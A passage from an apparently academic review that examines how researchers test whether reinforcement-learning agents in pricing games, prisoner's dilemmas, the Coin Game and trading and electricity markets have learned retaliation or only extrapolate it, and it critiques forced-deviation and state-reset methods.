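An opponent from another training run has an irregular policy, so it is hard to tell which agent caused a failure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore also tested their agents against opponents with simple, known rules. One played grim trigger, and 1,577 of the 2,048 frozen agents (77 per cent) undercut it within four periods and never went back to cooperating.

The test has to start from a cooperative state, so the researchers started play with both sides at the cooperative price. From a random state, the grim-trigger opponent usually treats the starting price as a defection and switches to the competitive price at once. It then behaves just like an opponent that always charges the competitive price, so an agent would play the same way against both even if it could respond to a threat.

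They interpret the result as a sign that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But no policy with one period of memory could have recognised this opponent in time, because until the first undercut it charges the same price as an opponent that never retaliates.

The result also depends on where each agent had settled in training. If a frozen agent and its partner had settled on the same constant price, the agent would keep charging it in a test that started there. The agents that undercut must therefore have started either away from their usual path or partway through a price cycle. For those away from their path, the test counted a low price as a failure to cooperate, while a forced-deviation test would count it as retaliation.

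The results against all nine scripted opponents are stronger evidence that the agents' policies don't work well outside the pair. The agents' index averaged 0.155 and ranged from 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. An index of 0.22 means a price of about 1.57. The most profitable price in a single period against that opponent is about 1.66, so the agents neither matched its price nor undercut it by the most profitable amount.

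A direct test of retaliation should have the scripted opponent start at the price the agent had settled on, undercut it for a few periods, and then return to it. The audit used this sequence to check its hand-built punishment rules.

### Which price triggers the response

An agent with one period of memory sees its own last price and its rival's, and either could trigger a price cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Matteo Courthoud trained agents that saw only their own last price. They still learned to charge high prices. When Courthoud forced one of them to undercut, the rival kept its price unchanged because it couldn't see the cut. The deviating agent in effect punished itself by lowering its own price further before returning to the old level. It earned more in the period of the forced cut but less in the periods that followed.

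The way the agent explores keeps it from unlearning this. Late in training, it occasionally tries a price cut at random and earns more in that period. In the next period, its current policy responds to its own low price with another cut, which lowers its profit. It therefore learns a low value for the first cut. To discover that it could have held the slightly lower price, it would have to make the right random choice twice in a row, which almost never happens by then.

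Self-punishment can deter an agent from following up on its own price cuts, but it is not a conditional strategy, because the agent never reacts to its partner. It also doesn't protect the agent from a partner that undercuts, and in Courthoud's retraining test the retrained agent learned to exploit it.

Courthoud used only five prices and a market with much stronger competition than in the game of Calvano and colleagues, so the result doesn't show how much self-punishment matters in that game, where the rival also cuts its price.

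Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that saw only their own last price. In the markets with higher costs, these agents reached high profits and kept them when paired with agents they hadn't trained with. This is expected, because such an agent sets the same sequence of prices whoever it plays. The researchers call this collusion robust, but here that means only that the partner can't influence the agent. Profits fell when the agents kept learning with their new partners.

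Arslan and colleagues found the same contrast in agents whose prices came mainly from a Q-learning table. Exchanging partners lowered profits by 0.33 on the profit-gain scale when agents could see their rival's price, but by only 0.02 when they couldn't. Among agents that couldn't see their rival's price and had kept the same partner, a four-step price cut was immediately profitable and drew no response in 80 per cent of tests.

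Arslan and colleagues also hid the rival's price from agents that had trained with it visible. If that price triggers the punishment, hiding it should weaken the response to a forced cut. The estimated change was small, but too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Even a clear reaction to the rival's price need not be punishment. In most of their set-ups, an agent that only maximised its current profit would have produced a third to a half of the measured reaction.

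A more precise test would change only one agent's memory. After a forced cut, the researcher could show the rival the low price but replace it with the usual price in the deviator's memory. The deviator would then have no remembered cut to react to in the next period, and any price cut by the rival would be a response to the deviation.

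## Conditional cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and other social dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with one period of memory has only four states, so researchers can reset it to each one and record its move.

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov all cooperate after CC and defect after CD, so the first response to an opponent's forced defection doesn't distinguish them. Resetting the state to DC and to DD distinguishes all three, because only tit-for-tat cooperates after DC and only Pavlov cooperates after DD.

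Some learning methods produce probabilities instead of fixed moves, so the researcher has to repeat each reset many times to estimate them. With a hundred repetitions, an estimate near 50% still has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### What Q-learners do in each state

Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learning agents with human players, and read these four moves from the trained agents' Q-tables. A lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12, and each player earned 25 if both defected. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. The table gives the share of agents with each policy at a discount factor of 0.95.

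| Policy | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 34% | 23% | 3% |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 17% | 19% | 6% |
| Pavlov | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 2% | 9% | 64% |
| Other | 28% | 18% | 10% |

Win-shift-lose-shift, a previously undocumented strategy, cooperates after DD and defects after everything else. Two agents with this policy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suppose R is 48 and a researcher forces one agent to defect in a round when both would have cooperated. That agent earns 50 instead of 48, and its partner defects in the next round, as it would have done without the deviation. Play then continues as it would have anyway, and the deviating agent keeps the extra 2. Without a comparison to undisturbed play, the partner's defection would look like retaliation.

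The Pavlov result at R = 32 is also misleading. Kasberger and colleagues describe Pavlov as an equilibrium there, but by Usui and Ueda's condition it would need a discount factor above (50 − 32)/(32 − 25), or about 2.6, which is impossible. So a tenth of the agents had a punishment that can't deter cheating. These agents had made only about 20 random visits to each table entry. When Kasberger and colleagues raised that number to 1,000, the share of agents at R = 32 that always defected was 92 per cent. At R = 40, where Pavlov does deter cheating, the same change raised the cooperation rate from 55 to about 85 per cent.

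People played differently from the agents. In the most cooperative versions of the game, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and close variants made up 83 to 95 per cent of the human strategies, and Pavlov and win-shift-lose-shift did not appear. People also cooperated more than agents that explored the standard amount. At R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, for instance, people cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds and these agents in 55 per cent.

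Part of the difference in strategies arises because the human players changed partners after each repeated game, while each agent kept the same partner throughout training. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched agents at random within groups of ten, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except at the highest discount factor with R at 40 or 48. Training also took longer in these groups, which may explain some of the change.

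The most successful Q-learning agents in a simple pricing game also learned a version of Pavlov. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, trained them to sell to 60 customers who pay at most 4 and buy from the cheapest seller. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each, and one who undercuts to 3 earns 180. If both then charged the competitive price of 1 for one round and returned to 4, the undercutter would earn 90 less in that round. At Werner's discount factor of 0.95, that loss outweighs the gain of 60, so even a one-round punishment would deter undercutting.

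Werner then froze the agents and had people play against them. Markets with two agents had higher prices than markets with two people, but prices in mixed markets were similar to those in all-human markets. Results in the mixed markets varied greatly because people tried many different strategies against the agents.

### How well forced deviations identify a policy

Resetting an agent to every state becomes less practical as its memory grows. With two rounds of memory, an agent's policy table has 16 rows, which allows 65,536 possible policies, most of which have no name. Kasberger and colleagues therefore used forced deviations for agents with two or three rounds of memory. They let each trained pair play 50 rounds, forced one agent to deviate in three of those rounds, and estimated which mix of 25 known strategies best explained the other agent's moves.

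They also tried forced deviations on agents with one round of memory, where they could compare the estimates with the actual tables, a rare check on how much a forced deviation reveals. The two methods mostly agreed, and at R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95 both put win-shift-lose-shift at 64 per cent. The largest gap was at R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.9, where the forced deviations suggested that 80 per cent of agents always defected, while the tables showed 68 per cent. Some unusual policies probably looked like constant defection because three deviations never reached the states where those policies cooperate.

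### Punishment that nobody learned

Knowing an agent's move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round doesn't show how it learned those moves. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that Q-learning agents that start out always defecting can learn to play Pavlov. The simplest version of the proof assumes that both players use the same Q-table and never explore.

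Bertrand and colleagues use the payoffs of Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game with *g* = 1.8, so mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3.6 and mutual defection gives each 2. Their discount factor is 0.6.

1. Both agents defect in every round, and the entry for defecting after DD approaches 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If the entry for cooperating after DD started between 5 and 6.5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and the agents begin to cooperate after DD.
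2. They now play win-shift-lose-shift and alternate between CC and DD. The entry for defecting after CC approaches 6.5. If the entry for cooperating after CC started between 6.5 and 9, the agents eventually cooperate after CC as well.
3. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the entry for cooperating after CC rises towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9.

The agents now play Pavlov, but neither has ever been in CD or DC. They share a table and don't explore, so they always make the same move as each other. They defect after CD and DC only because of the table's initial values. A forced defection would still produce the full Pavlov sequence. That sequence would even deter cheating, since the cheater would gain 0.2 and lose 1.6 in the next round.

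Bertrand and colleagues also prove a version for agents that explore, which reach either Pavlov or win-shift-lose-shift with high probability. The proof depends on random moves being too rare to shift the other entries very far. The researchers present Pavlov as a more strategic kind of cooperation than memoryless agents can achieve, because it withstands a deviation by one player. This is true of the finished policy, but in the proof the punishing moves remain in the policy because the agents have little or no experience of them.

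Their experiment with neural networks is better evidence of learned punishment. The agents trained against a random opponent for 500 iterations and then against themselves, while exploration fell from 50 to 1 per cent. They first defected in every state, then started to cooperate after CD, and later after DD and CC. They went back to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000. Since they had cooperated after CD in between, this final response can't simply be left over from the start, but it could still be a side effect of updates for other states.

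Starting values can also determine how agents respond in situations they have experienced. In *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, Komatsu (2026) trained Q-learning agents on a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so there is no temptation to defect that punishment could deter. Every 100 rounds, Komatsu reset the agents to one of the four states at random, so they kept returning to off-path states.

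When the tables initially favoured Pavlov and the agents explored only 2 per cent of the time, both agents still played Pavlov at the end of 999 of 1,000 runs. The table entries had typically moved to the values that theory predicts for two Pavlov players. The agents had therefore learned the consequences of punishing, and their learned values still favoured it. When the agents began by choosing entirely at random, all 1,000 pairs learned to cooperate unconditionally, whatever the starting values.

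Researchers can check for this by retraining agents with different starting values. Kasberger and colleagues tried five alternatives and found a broadly similar mix of strategies each time, as one would expect for agents that begin with full exploration. When they kept exploration at 5 per cent or more throughout, win-shift-lose-shift became less common but did not disappear, so a lack of late exploration only partly explains it.

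### Agents that anticipate their partner's learning

Q-learning treats the partner as part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes into account that the partner is learning too. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected discounted payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²), treating θ² as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

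V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η × (the gradient of V² with respect to θ²)

Here Δθ² is the partner's expected next learning step, and η is the step size the agent assumes its partner uses. The step depends on θ¹, so the agent can influence what its partner learns. For example, if agent 1 becomes more likely to defect after a round in which it cooperated and agent 2 defected, defecting becomes less profitable for agent 2. Agent 2's next learning step then moves towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. An ordinary learner's updates don't account for this effect, so it has less reason to learn to retaliate.

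Foerster and colleagues trained agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round. After 50 training runs, ordinary learners had a near-zero probability of cooperating in every state. Most LOLA agents, which take their opponent's learning into account, were likely to cooperate in the first round and after the opponent cooperated, and likely to defect after the opponent defected, which is tit-for-tat.

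The researchers classified 81 per cent of LOLA agents and 21 per cent of ordinary learners as playing tit-for-tat. Their criterion seems to have been loose, because ordinary learners earned −1.98 on average and would have earned about −1.8 if a fifth of the pairs had really cooperated. The LOLA agents' average payoff of −1.06 is clearer evidence than the classification that most of them cooperated.

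*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also used a loose definition of tit-for-tat. It counted a pair of agents as having learned tit-for-tat if the pair earned more than 80 per cent of the best possible payoff and each agent cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. The study found that LOLA often leads to constant defection when the policy is a neural network, because its updates depend on how the network encodes the policy. The paper's own method, POLA, largely removes this dependence, and agents trained with it learned tit-for-tat more reliably.

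In one version of Zhao and colleagues' game, each player gets 0.33 for mutual cooperation, and a lone defector gets 0.665. Suppose an agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability 0.64 after its partner defects. It could be classified as a tit-for-tat player, yet a partner that always defects would average about 0.43 per round, more than it would get by cooperating. To deter even a very patient partner, the agent would have to cooperate less than half the time after a defection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and they also report the cooperation probabilities, which readers need to judge deterrence.

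Whether LOLA agents learn to cooperate also depends on how they model the partner's learning. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found that, in a related prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents nearly always cooperated when each assumed that its partner's learning steps were about three times their actual size. When they assumed much smaller steps, they always defected.

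LOLA agents can also look several learning steps ahead. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), they cooperate when they look a few steps ahead, but when they look many steps ahead they extort an ordinary learner, making it cooperate on unfair terms. Even in the original LOLA experiments, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which earned −1.54. An agent that defects after CD may therefore be enforcing unfair terms. A reset to CC helps detect this, because an agent that always cooperates after CC can't earn more than its partner once both are cooperating.

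### When defection takes more than one move

In spatial dilemmas, agents move around a grid, and defecting means doing something harmful over several steps. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins that appear one at a time. An agent gets 1 point for each coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents take every coin they can reach, each scores zero on average.

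Foerster and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while ordinary learners collected coins regardless of colour. This shows that LOLA pairs cooperate, but not that either agent would respond if the other stopped cooperating.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing one agent with a script that always takes the shortest path to the coin, whatever its colour. POLA agents scored close to 0 against it, the best possible result, which requires taking the other agent's coins too. The same agents collected mostly their own colour when they played each other, so they were responding to their partner's behaviour. The games between POLA agents are essential to this conclusion, because an agent that always defects would also do well against the script.

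A script that never stops defecting is in effect a forced deviation of unlimited length. It shows that the agent stops cooperating, but not how many stolen coins that takes or whether the agent would cooperate again if its partner went back to collecting its own coins. A grim-trigger agent and a tit-for-tat agent would do equally well against this script.

### Built-in retaliation

Some agents retaliate because their designers programmed them to. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced the Coin Game, and their 2017 method extends tit-for-tat to similar games. As Foerster and colleagues describe it, the method trains one fully cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then builds an agent that switches between them to encourage its partner to cooperate. Training produces the two policies, but the designers decide that defection should trigger the switch. Retaliation by such an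 agent is therefore evidence that it can recognise defection in a complicated setting, but not that learning produces reciprocity.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent has a network that learns which actions by others reduce its reward. The agent can fine others for those actions by giving up some of its own reward. A fixed formula sets the probability of punishment, which starts at 1 and falls each time a period of punishment fails to reduce defection. Against a partner that never changes its behavior, the probability falls to about 0.1 after ten periods.

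Tang and colleagues tested the agents against scripted partners in a public goods game and in a stag hunt, where agents can hunt a valuable stag together or a less valuable hare alone. The agents punished constant defectors often at first and then less and less, and spared constant cooperators. The decline follows from the formula, but the network learned to distinguish degrees of harm. In the public goods game, the agents imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79 and 70 per cent of it for two levels of partial contribution, and no fine for a full contribution.

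The same study shows that agents that punish differently can be hard to tell apart in ordinary play. In one variant, the probability of punishment stayed at 1. When agents of the same kind played together, the variant and the original earned almost identical total rewards in all four spatial games, for example 24.63 and 24.62 in the Coin Game, because there was little defection left to punish. They behaved quite differently against scripted defectors, because the variant kept punishing at a high rate even though the punishment had no effect.

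### Choosing the deviation and resetting memory

Overriding one move is enough to force a defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Coin Game it may only send the agent on a detour. The number of steps the agent needs to reach a coin depends on its position, so forcing a fixed number of steps would produce a theft in some trials and not in others. It makes more sense to define the deviation by its result, such as one stolen coin, and to override the agent's moves until that happens.

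Identical scripts can cause different amounts of harm. In Tang and colleagues' stag hunt, the number of hares a scripted defector caught varied from one period to the next, which made the punishment rate noisy. Researchers can reduce this noise by replaying each trial with the same random events but without the deviation.

Forcing an agent to take a coin of its partner's colour also changes the agent's position, and the partner may react to that alone. A useful control would be to force the agent along the same path but make the coin the agent's own colour. If the partner's behaviour changes only when the coin is the partner's colour, the partner is responding to the taking of its coin rather than to the agent's movement.

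The length of the deviation also affects what the experiment tests. A single stolen coin tests whether the partner tolerates an isolated offence, while several in a row test whether it retaliates against a pattern. Testing forgiveness requires the deviator to then resume cooperating for long enough that its partner could notice.

State resets are harder when an agent's memory is separate from the game state. In the four-state prisoner's dilemma, the agent remembers only the last pair of moves, so a reset sets the situation and the memory together. The Coin Game agents of Foerster and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues use recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. Their choices depend on both this hidden state and their current observations.

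The agents see only their own positions and that of the current coin. The grid doesn't show who took the last coin or what colour it was, so the same grid can follow either a theft or a long period of cooperation. If a researcher rearranges the grid but keeps the agent's hidden state, the agent remembers events that didn't lead to the new grid. Clearing the hidden state removes this mismatch but also erases any record of whether the partner has cheated. Neither reset can put the agent in the state it would be in just after its partner stole a coin.

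To create that state, the researcher can feed the network a recorded sequence of observations that includes the theft, then let it choose freely. The recording should come from play that the agent could plausibly have experienced, or the hidden state may be one that never arose in training. A forced deviation avoids this problem for the partner, because its hidden state updates as it observes the theft. But the forced theft also changes the deviator's hidden state, which may affect what it does once it can choose freely again. If the aim is to measure only the partner's response, a scripted cooperator can replace the deviator after the theft.

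## Whether a neural network learned its response or extrapolated it

If an agent uses a table, researchers can tell from a log of visits which entries were never used and so still hold their initial values. A neural network computes every response from the same weights, so its response in a state it never visited may come from training in other states.

### Untouched and out-of-date entries

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the off-path entries in their agents' tables as effectively untrained, although they don't report visit counts. Their experiment with finer price grids helps show where that description applies, because each entry in a larger table received fewer updates.

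| Prices on the grid | Entries in the table | Average updates per entry | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

With 200 prices, two million updates can reach at most a quarter of the entries, so at least three-quarters are untrained. Calling the entries untrained is misleading when there are only 15 prices. At the exploration rate of the original pricing experiment, each entry then gets about twenty random visits, which leave only about 4 per cent of its initial value. Most of those visits happen while the rival is still pricing at random, so the entries are trained but out of date. As the price grid gets finer, untouched entries replace out-of-date ones and collusion falls.

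A finer grid wouldn't deprive a network of training data as it would a table, because two neighbouring prices are nearly the same input, and what the network learns about one also affects the other. The visit count for a single state is therefore much less informative for a network than for a table.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether networks learn genuinely conditional responses. They also say that their argument that two frozen agents must end up in a cycle doesn't apply to networks. But it does apply to deterministic networks that choose among fifteen prices and see only the last pair of prices, since there are only 225 possible pairs. It doesn't apply to agents that can charge any price in a range, like Frick's.

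### One training history, three responses

A very small network is enough to show how a response to undercutting can arise without any experience of undercutting. Suppose an agent sets its price with the formula

next price = b × own last price + c × rival's last price

Suppose also that the two agents' prices were always equal in training and rose gradually to 1.78, and that each agent learned to repeat the price it saw. This training makes b + c equal to 1 but can't determine b and c separately, because the two inputs were always equal. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays at its initial value.

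| Starting weights (b, c) | Final weights (b, c) | Response after the rival cuts from 1.78 to 1.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.70 |
| −0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 1.78 |

All three agents end up charging 1.78 in undisturbed play. Two of them respond to a price cut by cutting their own price, although neither has ever been undercut by its rival. This response is incidental generalization, but in a forced-deviation test it would look like mild retaliation.

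A forced price rise would help distinguish a learned response from an extrapolated one. If the rival raised its price to 1.92, the agent with equal weights would raise its own to 1.85. This simple kind of extrapolation can't explain a network that lowers its price after both a cut and a rise.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers can test in several ways whether a network learned its response:

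- **Log the visits.** Record when each agent met the tested state, or one close to it, and what the other agent was doing at the time.
- **Follow the response through training.** Save copies of the networks at intervals, freeze them, and force the same deviation on each copy.
- **Withhold states.** Train new agents without any updates from the tested state or its neighbours, then run the test.
- **Test untrained networks.** Force the same deviation on networks that still have their random starting weights.
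- **Repeat the training with other seeds.** Each seed gives the network different starting weights and different random moves.

The most direct of these tests is to withhold states near the tested one during training. If agents trained this way respond just as strongly as agents that trained on those states, they didn't need that training to produce the response. The withheld band has to be wide enough, since a network trained at 1.60 and 1.64 will have a fairly definite response at 1.62. Withholding states may also change the price at which the agents settle, so the two groups need to be compared at similar prices.

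Following the response through training is easier. In Frick's agents, the average price a policy sets in each state depends only on the weights of the network that chooses prices. Rerunning the test therefore requires only a saved copy of that network, not the stored experiences or the network that estimates profits. Frick used saved copies to track the share of unprofitable deviations at five points in training.

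The comparison with untrained networks shows how much of a response comes from the network's starting weights and architecture. An untrained network can't reproduce the example above, because the response there comes from training on other states. A closer control would be a network trained only on undisturbed play.

Repeating the training with different seeds has a similar limit, because a response that appears in every run may still be extrapolation. A response that comes from leftover starting weights should vary from seed to seed, as it does in the table. But if the starting weights are small, nearly every seed will end close to b = c = 0.5 and respond with a price of about 1.70.

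None of the four studies of network agents discussed next withheld states or tested untrained networks. Three of them repeated training with many seeds, and one examined how often its deviation occurred during training.

### Retaliation between trading agents

The clearest retaliation among these studies comes from a trading game. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of agents in which each agent must sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both agents. Part of the drop lasts only for that step, and the rest is permanent. An agent's cost is how much less it earns than if it sold everything at the opening price of 10.

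The two agents' combined loss is smallest if both sell ten units at every step. By the study's price formula, each then loses 13 on a holding worth 1,000. But each can reduce its own loss by selling more at the start, before the other has pushed the price down. If both do this, as in the Nash equilibrium, both lose more, so selling slowly at first is the cooperative choice.

Each agent sees the current price, its remaining units, the step number, and the history of prices and its own trades in the current episode. It can't see the other agent's trades, but the researchers made random price movements negligible, so it can infer from an unexpected fall in the price that the other agent has sold more. The agents remember nothing from earlier episodes, so any punishment has to happen within the episode's ten steps.

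Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents for 40,000 episodes each using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps towards actions that earned more than expected. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both had sold at an even pace.

The researchers used separate training to find a profitable deviation. They averaged the selling schedules of all twenty agents and wrote a program that followed this average whatever happened. They then trained a new agent against the program ten times, and each time it found a schedule with a lower cost than the twenty-agent average. They used the average of these ten schedules as the deviation.

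They then froze the original pairs and forced one agent to make only the first trade of that deviation. From the second step on, the agent followed its own policy again. In every pair, the other agent sold more than usual in steps 2 to 5 and less later, so the price fell while the deviator still had units to sell.

To measure how the response affected payoffs, the researchers repeated the forced trade with an opponent that kept to its usual schedule. The deviation was profitable against this opponent, but when the opponent responded, the deviator lost more than it had gained, in all ten pairs and whichever agent deviated. The punishing agent earned about as much as it would have by keeping to its schedule.

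Koulouris and Campajola report that the deviator's loss exceeded its gain in all 10,000 test cases, which consist of 500 episodes for each pair of agents and each choice of deviator. The 500 episodes are nearly identical because the price has almost no noise and the frozen policies have no randomness. The evidence therefore amounts to ten pairs, each tested with either agent as the deviator.

They also check whether the responding agent shifted enough of its selling to account for the deviator's loss. This check adds little, because the price formula guarantees a large enough shift whenever the loss is at least as large as the gain.

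### Did the trading agents learn it?

The response is very small. The responding agent's sales changed by less than about 0.1 units at each step, and by no more than about half a unit out of 100 in total. By the study's inequality, a shift of that size can raise the deviator's cost by roughly 0.3 per cent, excluding the effect of the deviator's later adjustments. That is enough to cancel a small gain, but a network that had learned nothing about deviations could easily change its output this much when its input changes slightly.

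The study's ten agents trained against the fixed program could have served as a good control for extrapolation, because they had never met an opponent that varied its schedule or one that punishment could have influenced. If the program's first trade had been changed and these agents had also sold faster, their response would have been extrapolation. A similar response in the original pairs would then be weak evidence of a learned punishment.

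Koulouris and Campajola also sampled thousands of schedules close to the responding agent's own. Some would have given it a higher payoff while doing less harm to the deviator. They see this as a sign that the agent punishes even when a more profitable plan is available. But training rewarded each agent only for its own payoff, and PPO doesn't account for how punishing an opponent now might change what the opponent learns. An agent that had often met this situation in training should have moved towards the more profitable plan. The finding therefore fits at least as well with a response that training never refined.

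To find evidence from training, the researchers counted the episodes in which either agent happened to make a first trade within 0.01 units of the tested one. These episodes became more common until around episode 18,000 and then rarer, as did those in which the other agent responded by selling more. The researchers' interpretation is that agents tried the deviation, were punished, and gradually stopped.

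The rise and fall could also come from the way the agents explored. Each agent adds random noise to its trade, and the researchers reduced the spread of that noise about sixteenfold over the first 30,000 episodes. If the tested trade lies a distance D from the agent's usual one, and the noise has a standard deviation of s, the chance of landing very close to the tested trade is proportional to

(1/s) × e^(−D²/2s²)

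As s shrinks, this chance rises until s equals D and then falls. The count of matching trades would therefore go up and then down even if the usual trade never changed. The share of matching trades that drew extra selling would be more informative, because it doesn't depend on how often the trades occur. The researchers could do better still by forcing the trade on copies of the agents saved at different points in training.

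The counts show that the agents met this deviation many times during training. PPO also discards each batch of experience after using it, yet the response persisted to the end of training, long after matching trades had become less common. This makes a retained strategy more plausible here than in studies without a record of training, but it doesn't show that experience of deviations produced the response.

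### Airline tickets and inflation

Two studies of pricing agents found much less retaliation. Both used deep Q-networks (DQN), a version of Q-learning in which a network replaces the table and trains on stored past experiences.

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) studies two sellers with limited stock to sell by the end of a 20-period episode, like airlines selling seats on a flight. The limited stock raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, while the monopoly price stays at 1.93. In theory, collusion should unravel because nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both sellers should undercut then. That removes the threat of punishment in the period before, and so on back to the start.

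The researchers trained 100 pairs of DQN agents, whose profits ended 23 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The agents raised their prices together during each episode and undercut near the end. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price in period 1 or 9, the other reacted only slightly and both soon returned to their earlier pattern. Over the episode, the deviator broke even on the cut and its rival lost about 0.2 per cent.

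The deviating agent broke even, which is consistent with a weak punishment. By the study's demand formula, an agent earns about 10 per cent more in the period when it cuts its price from halfway between the two benchmarks to the competitive level. That gain is about 0.5 per cent of an episode's profit, so the mild reaction and the deviator's own return to higher prices must have cost it about the same amount.

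Friedrich and colleagues also mapped an agent's preferred price for every pair of previous prices at several points in the episode, which is a state reset without the later play. On average, the agent lowered its price after its opponent had undercut it. In the middle of the episode, it returned to its old price or a higher one after its own price cuts. They conclude that the agents know the competitive strategy and choose to collude through rewards and punishments.

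The map alone can't support that conclusion, because a network has an output for every pair of prices, including pairs that rarely came up in training, and a smooth average over 100 networks may hide large differences between them. The agents' behaviour near the deadline is better evidence that they learned something about the future, because they reached the deadline in every training episode.

The same market also gives a reason to doubt that retaliation keeps prices up. Agents trained with PPO colluded more than the DQN agents, with an index of 0.43, but didn't seem to punish deviations much. They undercut an opponent that charged more than they did, and tended to reset the price after the opponent deviated. But with unlimited stock, the DQN agents colluded more and reacted more strongly to a forced cut.

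Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found almost no punishment. Their DQN agents faced costs that rose from time to time, following inflation data from ten countries. Profits were 32 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level with inflation and 27 per cent without it, and the agents usually charged about 60 per cent more than their costs. The researchers forced one agent to cut its price to the competitive level in period 350,000 of 400,000, and counted any price cut by the other agent within five periods as a punishment. The other agent made such a cut in 2 of 50 runs.

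Tinoco and colleagues suggest that DQN agents may learn different strategies than agents with tables do. The DQN agents in the airline market did react, though weakly, so using DQN doesn't rule out a response. Differences in exploration are another possible explanation. In the airline study, each agent still chose its price at random 1.5 per cent of the time at the end, or about 300 times in 20,000 periods. In the inflation study, exploration faded so quickly that after about period 200,000 each agent would make, on average, only one more random choice in the rest of the run.

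By the time of the test, the agents' stores of 20,000 experiences had probably contained no random price cuts for about 130,000 periods. The networks kept training on undisturbed play throughout. A response to price cuts would have survived this unchanged in a table, but each update to a network can alter it. The 48 agents that didn't react may never have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have learned to and then lost the response, as Frick's agents did once their stores contained only identical experiences. Forcing the same deviation on copies saved before period 200,000 would help distinguish these possibilities.

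The set of available actions also affects how visible a response is. A DQN agent charges whichever of fifteen prices has the highest estimated value, so a small change in its estimates usually leaves its price the same. The trading agents could sell any quantity, so even a slight change in the network's output changed how much they sold. This may partly explain the contrast between ten pairs out of ten and two runs out of fifty.

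### Electricity markets

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) reports mixed results. The study simulated a market in which four power producers bid to supply electricity over transmission lines with limited capacity. Each producer's agent remembered market prices and its own recent bids, output and profits, but couldn't see the other producers' bids. The agents learned with TD3, a method in which one neural network chooses the bid and others estimate its value.

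The researchers trained agents in 18 scenarios and picked three for closer study, all with high prices, fairly stable bids and a profitable short-term deviation. In each, they made one producer bid for the highest immediate profit for several periods in a row. In the two scenarios with low demand, other producers lowered their bids, the deviator's profit fell, and bids later recovered, though in one of these scenarios only two of the three other producers reacted clearly. In the scenario with higher demand, the others didn't react and the deviator kept its gain.

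Because the researchers chose the scenarios where they most suspected collusion, the two-out-of-three figure cannot be used to estimate how often such agents punish. They also report no repeated training runs, so a different seed might have changed either result.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the agents with hardly any memory and very little concern for future profits. The punishment disappeared in both low-demand scenarios, but bids did not consistently fall. They conclude that the limited transmission lines gave producers enough market power to keep bids high without the threat of punishment, and that the agents had learned punishment as an additional mechanism.

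The result supports the point about high bids more strongly than the point about learning. An agent that can't remember a deviation can't respond to it, so removing the memory would also remove a response that came from extrapolation. Keeping the memory and lowering only the discount factor would be more informative. Agents trained to maximize only immediate profit have no incentive to learn a punishment that reduces it, so if they still showed the same response, it would probably be incidental.

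### Training retaliation away

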